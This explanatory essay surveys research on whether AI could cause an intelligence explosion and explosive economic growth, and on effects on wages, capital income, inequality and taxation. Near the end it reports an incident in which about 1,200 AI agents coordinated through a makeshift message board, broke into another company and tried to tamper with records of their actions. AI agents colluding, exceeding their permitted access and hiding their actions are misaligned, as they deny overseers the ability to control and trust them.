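**Experiments.** AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run, but the calculations by Chan and colleagues and by Tadepalli leave out the computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, while the final training of its models used 10%. If AI researchers and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, millions of extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

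Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in their relative prices. Their results range from no substitution to easy substitution. As Chan and colleagues interpret the data, much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If they do, software alone probably can't cause an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this constraint in that analysis, because they reduce the computing power needed for large training runs and experiments by the same proportion.

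Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at such predictions. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. This seems the most important obstacle to settle, since it could stop the loop even if AI could do every research task.

Many of the best improvements in algorithms help only with plenty of computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI models with and without particular inventions, then extrapolated the gains to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Inventions whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of about 2,700. The other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6 over the eleven years, or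 about 9% a year.

If a fixed stock of computers would allow only that 9% to continue, Tadepalli's efficiency return would drop from 1.07 to about 0.1, and no intelligence explosion would follow. He includes this estimate in his average, but it's much lower than the other three.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found inventions that suit large models because their supply of computing power kept growing, which made those inventions worth looking for. With a fixed supply, AI researchers would instead look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Their reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for using past values of r, because nobody knows how productive the new search would be.

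**Data.** Companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research is partly like this, because an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. This is harder in biology, where many results have to come from a laboratory. A shortage of data might therefore limit AI's abilities in AI research less than in other fields.

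Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that most improvements in algorithms also let models learn more from the same data, which would ease the data shortage. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is counted as progress in algorithms is progress in data, such as filtering out poor text. Filtering probably gives a one-off gain. Designing new exercises for models to learn from could bring gains for longer, and AI might be able to help with that.

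Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers can complete. They also cite a theoretical model by Davidson and three co-authors in which AI automates research on both software and hardware. In that model, progress explodes if automation is fast enough, even while some tasks are not automated. The model shows only that an explosion is possible, and there is little evidence on which tasks will stay hard for AI or how much they will limit progress.

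METR ran a small test of how far AI agents get in research on their own, in which people and agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. For people, each further 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general. Still, they fit a pattern in which AI quickly finds the easy improvements but people still have to find the hard ones.

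An acceleration could also stop because AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already uses half of what the chips can do, even perfect code would only double the speed. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down again until AI learned to improve something else.

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality doubles about every two weeks once progress speeds up tenfold. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, each new model would have to be about 100 times as good as the last to keep up that pace.

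Companies can avoid some of the wait for training by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by using more efficient methods to shorten training. It isn't clear how far either approach can go. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep cutting the training time of their successors, but Ord expects this time to eventually reach a minimum.

Ord calls the time it takes to complete one cycle of AI improving AI the generation time. Equations like Jones's leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord shows that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI capability can't become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is. Progress could still keep accelerating after the generation time stopped falling, but only if each generation brought a larger percentage improvement than the one before.

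## Would faster AI progress make the whole economy grow explosively?

AI companies could make ten years of AI progress in one year while the economy kept growing at 2% a year. AI capability is what AI systems can do, and researchers usually measure it with tests. An economy's productive capacity is how much it could make with its workers, machines and knowledge. Measured output, or GDP, is the market value of what it actually makes. A large gain in one can bring only a small gain in the next. For example, computers play chess better than any person, but people still pay to watch human champions.

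So far, AI capabilities have grown much faster than economic output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

### Two feedback loops

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises a 2026 model of how AI progress could spread to the rest of the economy. (Co-author Anton Korinek has since joined the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.) The model has two kinds of feedback. In the first, progress in one field of research helps the others. For instance, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In the second, higher output pays for more chips,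 and the extra AI workers that run on them raise output again.

Growth can accelerate even if no single field could manage it alone. Suppose that software and chips affect each other like this:

| | If software gets 1% better | If chips get 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.8% | +0.9% |
| Speed of chip progress | +0.1% | +0.8% |

On its own, each field has a feedback strength (Φ) of 0.8, so its growth would fade. If software gets 3% better and chips get 1% better, the speed of software progress rises by 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.9 = 3.3%, and the speed of chip progress rises by 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1%. In percentage terms, each field's speed rises 1.1 times as much as its level, so both growth rates go up.

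That 1.1 is the table's dominant (largest) eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a table like this multiplies a mix of changes without altering its proportions, here 3 to 1. As with Φ for a single technology, growth accelerates on its own when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

With two fields, growth accelerates if the product of the two cross effects is larger than the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here the cross effects give 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the shortfalls give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so growth accelerates. If better software raised the speed of chip progress by only 0.02%, the product of the cross effects would be 0.018, and progress in both fields would fade.

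### Why the threshold is only 13%

Davidson and colleagues estimate that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks that people now do, spread evenly across the economy. A simplified version of the calculation, using the returns to research (r) from earlier sections, gives the same answer.

Let "AI labour" be the number of chips, times their quality, times the efficiency of the software. Suppose that AI does every task and that AI labour grows by 1%. In the long run, this adds to AI labour in four ways:

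| Where the extra AI labour works | What it adds to AI labour |
|---|---|
| Chip research (r = 5) | 5% |
| Software research (r = 1) | 1% |
| Making goods and services | 1%, because higher output buys more chips |
| All other research (r = 1/3) | 0.5%, also through higher output |

The effects add up to 7.5%. If AI does only a fraction of the tasks, each effect shrinks in proportion. The loop sustains itself when 7.5 times that fraction is more than 1, which means AI must do more than about 13% of the tasks.

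Two thirds of the feedback comes from chip research, where an r of 5 is probably too high. With an r of 2, the threshold rises to 22%. In their summary, Davidson and his co-authors write that automating a task in chip research is about ten times as valuable as automating one in final production. In their full paper, they give a factor of five, which agrees with the table.

Growth responds slowly to automation at first. By one estimate, AI has to do 8% of tasks to double the long-run growth rate, but only another 5% (13% in total) to make growth explosive.

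The more serious problem is that the model sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks to 1, as did Zeira's model, which wrongly implied that growth accelerated in the twentieth century. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have taken over 13% of the remaining human tasks roughly every eight years since 1950. Growth did not explode during that time. The comparison is inexact because those machines did much less research than AI might, but it is a good reason to distrust a threshold this low.

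Davidson and his colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter. They show that AI could overcome them if it automated new tasks fast enough, but whether it would is an empirical question.

### Infinite output within six years

In their most dramatic calculation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified version above, software research contributes 1 and the rest of the economy contributes 5% of 6.5, or about 0.3, for a total of 1.3, which is above the threshold.

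The extra 5% lowers the r that software progress needs to accelerate. On its own, software needs an r above 1, but with help from the rest of the economy, about 0.7 is enough. Even the lowest central estimate in Tadepalli's compilation, 0.83 for computer chess, is above that.

The six-year date depends on several strong assumptions:

- AI already does all software research when the clock starts.
- Human tasks never hold back the tasks that AI does.
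- Returns to research stay at their past values, however advanced the technology becomes.
- Companies can build chips, data centres and power supplies as fast as they can pay for them.

Davidson and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and note that an economy just over the threshold could take many decades to explode.

### If AI could do almost any job

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons why output might grow by 30% a year if AI could replace people in most or all work.

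The first argument for explosive growth is increasing returns. If a country doubled its factories and workers, it should be able to make about twice as much, and with AI workers, investment could double both. A larger economy also does more research, so doubling every input would more than double output, and growth would accelerate.

This argument holds even if land or other fixed resources are somewhat scarce. If r is 0.32, as Bloom and his colleagues estimate for the American economy, growth accelerates as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by more than 60%, before counting any gain in technology. A similar r was too low for explosive growth in the earlier case, where machines did only the research and people still did the rest of the work.

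Their second argument is that if AI workers are cheap enough, people can build a great many of them, even without new technology. The next part discusses what an AI worker costs.

The third argument is that a one-off gain could be very large. With σ at 0.5, AI that did 90% of tasks at almost no cost would raise output 100-fold, provided all the freed workers and machines moved to the remaining tasks. Growth would average about 30% a year if that gain arrived over 17 years, and 12% if it took 40.

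Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. They report that Davidson put the chance at 30% in 2021, also assuming AI becomes advanced enough. Both figures are judgements about how far to trust the models, rather than results from them.

### How fast could robots and factories double?

Growth of 30% a year means doubling the stock of machines and AI workers every 2.6 years. The American capital stock is worth about 2.9 years of output, so saving a fifth of output adds about 7% a year to the stock before depreciation. Each machine would have to produce about five times as much as it does now for capital to grow by 30% a year with the same saving rate and 5% depreciation. Cheap AI workers would help, because machines produce more when they have more labour to work with.

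Erdil and Besiroglu estimated what an AI worker might cost. They assumed that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second and that AI could match a worker with the same amount of computing. At the chip prices they used, that comes to about $15,000. If people saved a fifth of output and spent it on AI workers and other machines, the economy would grow by 30% a year. The other rows below use the same equations with different costs:

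| Case | Cost per AI worker | Growth a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip prices halve | $7,500 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Their central estimate | $15,000 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Every AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% | 10 years |
| The brain does ten times as much computing | $150,000 | 6% | 12 years |

The robot price is roughly what a factory pays for a spot-welding robot. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would lower the price. But a welding robot can't do most physical work, and a more versatile one might cost more at first. The calculation also leaves out the rise in chip prices that a rush to build AI workers would cause.

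The table also excludes wear, although Erdil and Besiroglu assume a chip lasts three years when they calculate its cost. They find that with wear of about 30% a year, people would have to save 40% of output instead of 20%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but it would be a large change for the United States or Europe.

The nearest precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling that peak rate, with AI helping to build the factories, isn't far-fetched. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) replies that China started from a much lower base. This matters because a poor country can buy existing machines and methods, while the richest countries have to invent new ones.

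Building things also takes time. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, delays of a few years between paying for machines and getting them slow growth only slightly. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) treats this in more detail. It simulates how spending on computing power improves AI, how AI takes over tasks and how the extra output funds further investment, and it includes the added cost of expanding quickly. Such a model is useful for comparing assumptions, but it can't show how quickly people could build chip factories or power stations.

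### Could AI race ahead only in work that it can check?

The discussion so far treats AI capability as one quantity, so AI that gets better at AI research also gets better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to be narrow in the near term, occurring in software, mathematics, games and similar fields where an AI can try many answers and quickly check which ones work. Running a hospital ward or choosing where to build a shop has no such quick test, and data on how people do those jobs well may also be scarce.

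A narrow acceleration can sustain itself, because AI research needs only the skills that improve algorithms. Suppose the feedback strength for algorithms is 1.3, so their progress accelerates, but each 1% improvement in algorithms makes the next one 0.5% less useful for other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that combines these two effects, giving a total of 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 for broad capability. Because this is below 1, AI would improve ever more slowly at most jobs even as its algorithms improved ever faster.

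The economy would still gain, but weak links would limit the benefit. Very fast progress in mathematics might eventually help other sciences, though much of that benefit would have to wait for experiments and factories. A narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn new jobs from a few examples, which could turn a narrow acceleration into a broad one fairly quickly. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule this out.

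### Which obstacles would only delay growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth. The last column below shows what would follow if that objection were right.

| Objection | Likelihood of blocking it | Effect if right |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Delay, unless the limits are lasting and nearly global |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Capital delays growth; land and energy eventually end it |
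| Automation is slow | Unlikely | Delay |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | Unlikely | Prevention for as long as it lasts |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | The growth happens but doesn't show |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Weaker feedback |
| People prefer human work | Very unlikely | Prevention in GDP, but not in physical production |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | A reason for doubt, not an obstacle |
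| The laws of physics set limits | Very unlikely | A much later end |

Even if each of the nine objections had only a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was right would be 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be somewhat correlated, which lowers that figure, but the combined chance still helps explain why they give explosive growth only even odds.

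**Slow adoption** delays growth but doesn't prevent it if AI can eventually do everything, because most of the growth comes when the last few tasks are automated. Erdil and Besiroglu think the gap between AI's first clear effect on the economy and full automation could hardly exceed 30 to 40 years. But if the gain is one-off, a long enough delay can prevent explosive growth by spreading the gain over more years. If output rose 10,000-fold evenly over 80 years, it would grow 12% a year, which is extraordinary but well short of 30%.

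**The cost of computing power** could cause a delay much sooner. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, spending has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to keep up that pace. Spending that started at 1% of world output would exceed total world output in a little over five years. Long before then, either AI would have to make the economy grow much faster or growth in computing power would have to slow. Cunningham and colleagues list this as the danger that AI companies "run out of GDP", citing unpublished work by Basil Halperin.

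AI companies can grow faster than the economy for a while. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, and investors fund much of their spending in the hope of later profits. Each company therefore has its own feedback loop, in which better models bring in money for more chips, and this can continue while GDP hardly grows. But customers will eventually have to gain enough from AI to pay for it. This makes a narrow acceleration harder to finance than a broad one, because fewer industries would benefit.

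**Regulation** could slow the training of AI systems or their use. Governments might require licences for the largest training runs, ban unsupervised AI in courts and hospitals, or restrict the data companies can train on. Local opposition already has some effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last, because the gains from AI would be so large and because better algorithms keep making it cheaper to train. They compare AI to the British machines of the Industrial Revolution. Britain banned the export of some machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

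The British example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners who want it. It is weaker evidence about whether countries will limit a technology at home, as many have done with nuclear power. A country that permanently required people to supervise AI in medicine and law would keep those weak links. But preventing explosive growth worldwide would require similar, lasting rules in most large economies.

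### Which obstacles could prevent it?

If AI transforms much of the economy without causing lasting explosive growth, the most plausible reason is that some essential tasks always need people. It makes little difference whether they need people because AI is unreliable, the law requires it, or customers prefer a human teacher or therapist.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the one-off gain could still be explosive. In their pessimistic case, people keep a quarter of tasks, σ is 1/3 and output rises eightfold. They write that this would be enough for explosive growth if it took less than a decade, but growth of 30% a year would require it within eight years. The eightfold figure assumes that everyone who loses a job to AI can do one of the remaining jobs equally well. If nobody could switch, output would only double.

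They consider a σ of about 0.7 more realistic for consumer demand. At that value, output could rise about 2,000-fold if people kept 10% of tasks, compared with 27-fold at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for production. Much of the disagreement over whether human tasks would block explosive growth therefore depends on the value of σ, which is poorly measured.

Even if tasks that still need people limited GDP growth, energy use, chip production or military power could still grow explosively. Erdil and Besiroglu care more about these than about GDP, because they would change the world whether or not consumers valued the result.

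Shortages of land and energy would probably come too late to prevent explosive growth from starting. People have built on about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use grew in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would use up the rest in about 16 years. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, enough for about 26 years of such growth. In practice, growth would reach these limits sooner because people would want to keep most of that land and light for other purposes, though more efficient technology would delay them.

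The growth theory may be wrong. Clancy and Besiroglu note in *The Great Inflection?* that many economists doubt AI will speed up change dramatically. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from models in which output is proportional to capital, and that growth would fade if the exponent on capital were slightly lower. That is true of the simplest model, but in Erdil and Besiroglu's version, better technology makes up for some diminishing returns, so growth explodes for exponents from 0.68 upwards. The foundation also points out that ideas are getting harder to find, but the 0.68 threshold already accounts for that.

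Its evidence on migrants is a stronger objection. People who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close more than 40% of the gap between their old wages and American ones. They have the same skills as before, so much of the difference must come from the technology and institutions around them. Adding millions of AI workers might therefore raise output by less than the models predict if courts, planning offices and company management changed slowly.

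The foundation also cites the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that TFP rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage, with rare jumps in the size of the yearly increase. If AI made that increase ten times as large, TFP growth would jump from 2% to 20%. After ten years TFP would have tripled, so the same increase would amount to only 6.7% growth. On this view, AI could bring a burst of very fast growth, but growth would then slow down even if AI kept raising TFP by the same large amount every year.

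## What happens to wages and to the owners of capital?

If AI made the economy ten times as large, wages could still fall. With a fixed number of workers, the average wage depends on total output and on labour's share of it. If that share fell from 60% to 20%, wages would more than triple. At 6%, wages would be unchanged, and at 3% they would be half their original level.

In the past, machines took over a lot of work while wages rose roughly in line with output. Economists have used task models to work out whether this could continue as AI learns to do nearly everything.

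### Why wages can rise for a long time and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything people can, arrives when the threshold passes the hardest human task. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential.

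Automating a task affects wages in two ways. It raises output, because machines are more plentiful than workers, and higher output makes the remaining human work more valuable. But the people who used to do the task now compete for the other human tasks. This competition is mild at first and grows as fewer human tasks remain. When people lose one of 50 tasks, each remaining task gets about 2% more workers, but when they lose one of two, the last task gets twice as many.

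The table below uses Korinek and Suh's equations with σ at 0.5. A machine and a worker are equally good at any task that both can do, and a person working without machines earns a wage of 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
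| 95% | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 10 machines per worker, wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Beyond 91%, so few tasks need people that some workers do the same jobs as machines and earn no more than a machine does. Meanwhile, output reaches 11 times its starting level. In Korinek and Suh's more extreme example, where σ is 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

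A larger stock of machines delays the fall in wages. When machines can do 90% of tasks, having 100 machines per worker instead of 10 raises the wage from 1.2 to 30.5. Wages therefore depend on whether people build machines fast enough to keep up with automation.

With Korinek and Suh's main numbers, the stock of machines can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. If some tasks always remain for people, what happens to wages depends on the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year:

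- Up to 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster. They grow by 2% a year when automation is 1%, and by 18% when it is 9%.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down. At 12%, they grow by 12% a year.
- Above 18%, wages fall to what a machine earns.

Between 9% and 18%, output grows faster than wages, so labour's share shrinks towards zero. (The paper has it rising to 100%, which appears to be a slip.)

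Past automation was much slower than this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it was only 4.2% a year even in the computer industry. But the limits of 9% and 18% assume that machines in a fully automated economy would produce half their own value each year. If they produced 30%, the limits would be 4% and 8%.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
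| Business as usual | 1% of remaining human tasks each year | Grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, while wages settle at about 36% of their starting level. Trammell and Korinek caution that the size of this drop depends on how the modeller interprets today's data, because current wages and output are consistent with many different values for what a worker would produce once machines could do everything.

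The drop also requires machines that can replace people perfectly. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the people already there, wages are unchanged once investment catches up. If their skills differ, the existing workers gain as a group, though some may lose. By the same logic, wages could rise rapidly if robots were close but imperfect substitutes for people.

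Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. If 10% of income goes to minerals or other resources in fixed supply, wages in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, because the shortage limits how many machines are worth building. A society could support wages by reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people even if machines could do them.

### What would it cost to replace a worker?

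Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at a more distant future, in which AI can do any job with enough compute (computing power) and the supply of compute keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** is work that growth can't do without, such as producing energy and food or advancing science. Output can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its price rises without limit.
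- **Supplementary work** is work that people value but growth can do without. His examples include hospitality, crafts and live performance.

In his model, compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, because leaving any kind to a fixed number of people would hold back growth. People may still do some of this work alongside machines, and some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

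Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour, and AI becomes able to do the same work with $30 of compute an hour. Once compute is plentiful, no firm will pay a person more than $30 an hour for that work. If the accountant can also do work that would take $40 of compute an hour, the limit on the wage is $40 instead. For bottleneck work, the wage would settle at exactly $40. For supplementary work, it might be $35, and firms would keep employing people because they were cheaper than AI.

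Building more computers doesn't lower this limit in the long run. Extra compute can expand every kind of essential work at once, so each unit stays as valuable as before. Better algorithms don't necessarily lower the limit either. If all work came to need a tenth as much compute, each unit of compute would be worth ten times as much, and the limit would still be $40. The limit would fall if AI improved more at the accountant's work than at other work.

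Labour's share of income can therefore fall almost to zero while wages stay the same. Suppose every worker earns $40 an hour. If computers' work is worth as much as people's, workers receive half of all income. If it is worth 1,000 times as much, workers receive about 0.1%, but each still earns $40 an hour.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and at that rate it would match the world's 8.3 billion people in about eight years. Restrepo cites estimates of the brain's computing power that are up to 1,000 times higher, which would add up to another eight years.

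Wages can grow even while labour's share of income falls towards zero. In a second version of Restrepo's model, AI also does research, and better technology makes both people and compute more productive. If compute grows by 30% a year and ideas get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and his colleagues estimated, output grows by 40% a year and wages by 10%.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old incomes. He acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce resources such as land. The proof doesn't contradict Korinek and Suh, because it compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. In their model, wages after the collapse equal what people would earn working without machines, which is far less than they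 earn today.

How suddenly wages change depends on what is delaying automation. If compute is scarce, AI may be able to do an accountant's job for years before it is worth using. Firms switch only when the price of the compute needed for the job falls to the accountant's wage, so the wage doesn't drop suddenly. If compute is already plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, discovering it could cut the accountant's wage from $50 to $30 almost overnight.

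### Why capital's share could end at 100%, 36% or zero

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on private business, capital's share of income has three possible long-run values, depending on the last few tasks.

If machines eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100%, because production no longer needs workers.

If people always keep 3% of tasks, capital's share falls to zero. This is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease, in which nearly all spending goes to the human tasks. In the journey example, suppose a person and a machine each do a leg that takes an hour. When σ is 0.5, each leg's share of the time equals its share of costs. If the machine speeds up and finishes its leg in six minutes, the person's share of costs rises from 50% to 91%.

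If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share of income stays near 36%. As in the model by Aghion and his co-authors, cheaper machine work and further automation have opposite effects on that share. These effects nearly cancel out under the formula Jones and Tonetti chose for how hard each task is to automate.

Labour's share of income is a poor guide to how fast wages grow. In this model, when workers end up with all the income, growth eventually slows to about 0.5% a year. In Restrepo's version with research, workers end up with almost none of the income, but their wages can grow much faster.

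### Would inequality of wealth grow without limit?

Capital is distributed much less equally than wages, so a rising capital share of income would tend to widen inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

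One argument is that inequality was limited in the past because capital needed labour. When the rich built more factories, each factory earned less and workers earned more. If machines no longer needed workers, owners could keep adding machines without driving down their returns.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because poorer people hold more of their wealth in houses, which would gain little from automation. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South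 Africa in 2014.

Inequality would stop growing at that point if everyone saved the same share of income, earned the same returns, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses. But if one fortune grows by 12% a year and another by 10%, the ratio between them becomes six times as large in a century. Trammell and Patel note that private companies, which most people can't invest in directly, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. AI might narrow the gap in returns by helping small savers pool their money. They doubt the gap would disappear, however.

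Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income could rise a great deal without reaching 100%. For capital income to outgrow wages forever, each extra machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete, and savers want 3%, an extra machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fell below that, people would stop adding capital, and its share might settle at 70%. Albrecht recognises that technical progress could also keep returns high, but doesn't estimate which effect would be stronger.

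He is less convincing when he says labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it. In Restrepo's model, workers with perfect machine substitutes still earn what it would cost to replace them.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that property law would stay stable if AI could do everything, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also points out that people found new kinds of work after machines replaced most farm workers. That precedent is reassuring only if machines can't also do the new work.

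Taxes are also disputed. Trammell and Patel call for a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. The tax would have to be global because owners can move new investment to countries with lower taxes, and high returns would let them do this much faster than today. Taxing land and other natural resources would avoid this problem, but they account for only about 5% of income.

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means capital has to earn 10% before tax. People would build fewer machines until returns rose to 10%, and fewer machines would mean lower wages.

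This objection is strong during the transition, while workers still depend on machines. It is much weaker in a fully automated economy, where a worker's wage no longer depends on how many machines there are. The main drawback there would be slower growth. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, a 50% tax on capital income would cut long-run growth from 18% to 8% a year but leave wages unchanged.

Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today. In a note added in January 2026, they describe an alternative, a flat tax on spending whose revenue the government would divide equally among everyone. In a fully automated economy, the tax wouldn't discourage saving, and the payments would give an income to people who own nothing. But if large investors kept earning higher returns, ownership of capital would still keep becoming more concentrated.

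## Which questions does each approach make it possible to ask, and which does it set aside?

In Korinek and Suh's model, a 50% tax on capital would slow growth in a fully automated economy without lowering wages. Anyone who uses that result assumes that a government can still collect the tax, that humans still own the machines, and that the machines do what their owners want. People who write about intelligence explosions treat all three assumptions as uncertain, but they rarely mention taxes or prices.

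### Changing one thing at a time

Economists find the effect of a tax, a subsidy or a higher saving rate by comparing two economies that are otherwise identical, as the Solow example did with saving rates of 20% and 30%. The same method can show who gains from a change, or how quickly firms adopt a machine as it gets cheaper. It needs a stable background, so economists assume that property rights, the political system and human control of the economy stay the same, and that AI remains a kind of capital that people buy and own.

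They can keep this background fixed and still produce extraordinary growth. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically and break Kaldor's facts. An earlier version of their survey concentrates on the long run and sets the transition aside, so readers can use it to ask where wages might settle, but not how an accountant would pay the mortgage in the meantime.

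### When change outruns institutions

Chan and colleagues ask what stops working if AI progress becomes fast enough. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject patients one at a time. In computer security, attackers and defenders both work with software, so the defence might keep up. A model with a single level of technology can't represent this difference, because it leaves out the order in which inventions arrive.

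They also worry about oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the skill to fix them. In one incident, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A standard growth model would count those agents as capital, the same category as machinery and vehicles.

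Another concern is power, because companies, states and branches of government can restrain each other only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first.

These are questions about thresholds and speed, and researchers can discuss them without considering prices. The calculation in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast within 17 months includes no customers or investors, so it can't show who would pay for the electricity, which industries would use the new systems, or what would happen to programmers in the meantime. Chan and colleagues accept that slow experiments, supply chains and regulation might keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much.

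### A public debt equal to a year's output

Public debt is a useful test because growth and interest rates both affect it. Suppose a government owes as much as its country produces in a year. Its taxes exactly cover its spending apart from interest, and it borrows to pay the interest. Each year, the ratio of debt to output then changes by a factor of

(1 + i)/(1 + g)

where i is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is now the growth rate of output. If both are 2%, the ratio stays at 100%. If growth jumps to 20% and the interest rate doesn't move, the factor is 1.02/1.20 = 0.85, and ten years of that bring the ratio down to 20%. If the interest rate rises to 21%, the factor is slightly above 1 and the ratio ends at 109%.

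| Growth | Real interest rate | Debt after ten years (% of output) | The same, if the government also overspends by 3% of output a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 100 | 130 |
| 20% | 2% | 20 | 36 |
| 20% | 21%, but only on new borrowing | 50 | 81 |
| 20% | 21% on all debt | 109 | 140 |

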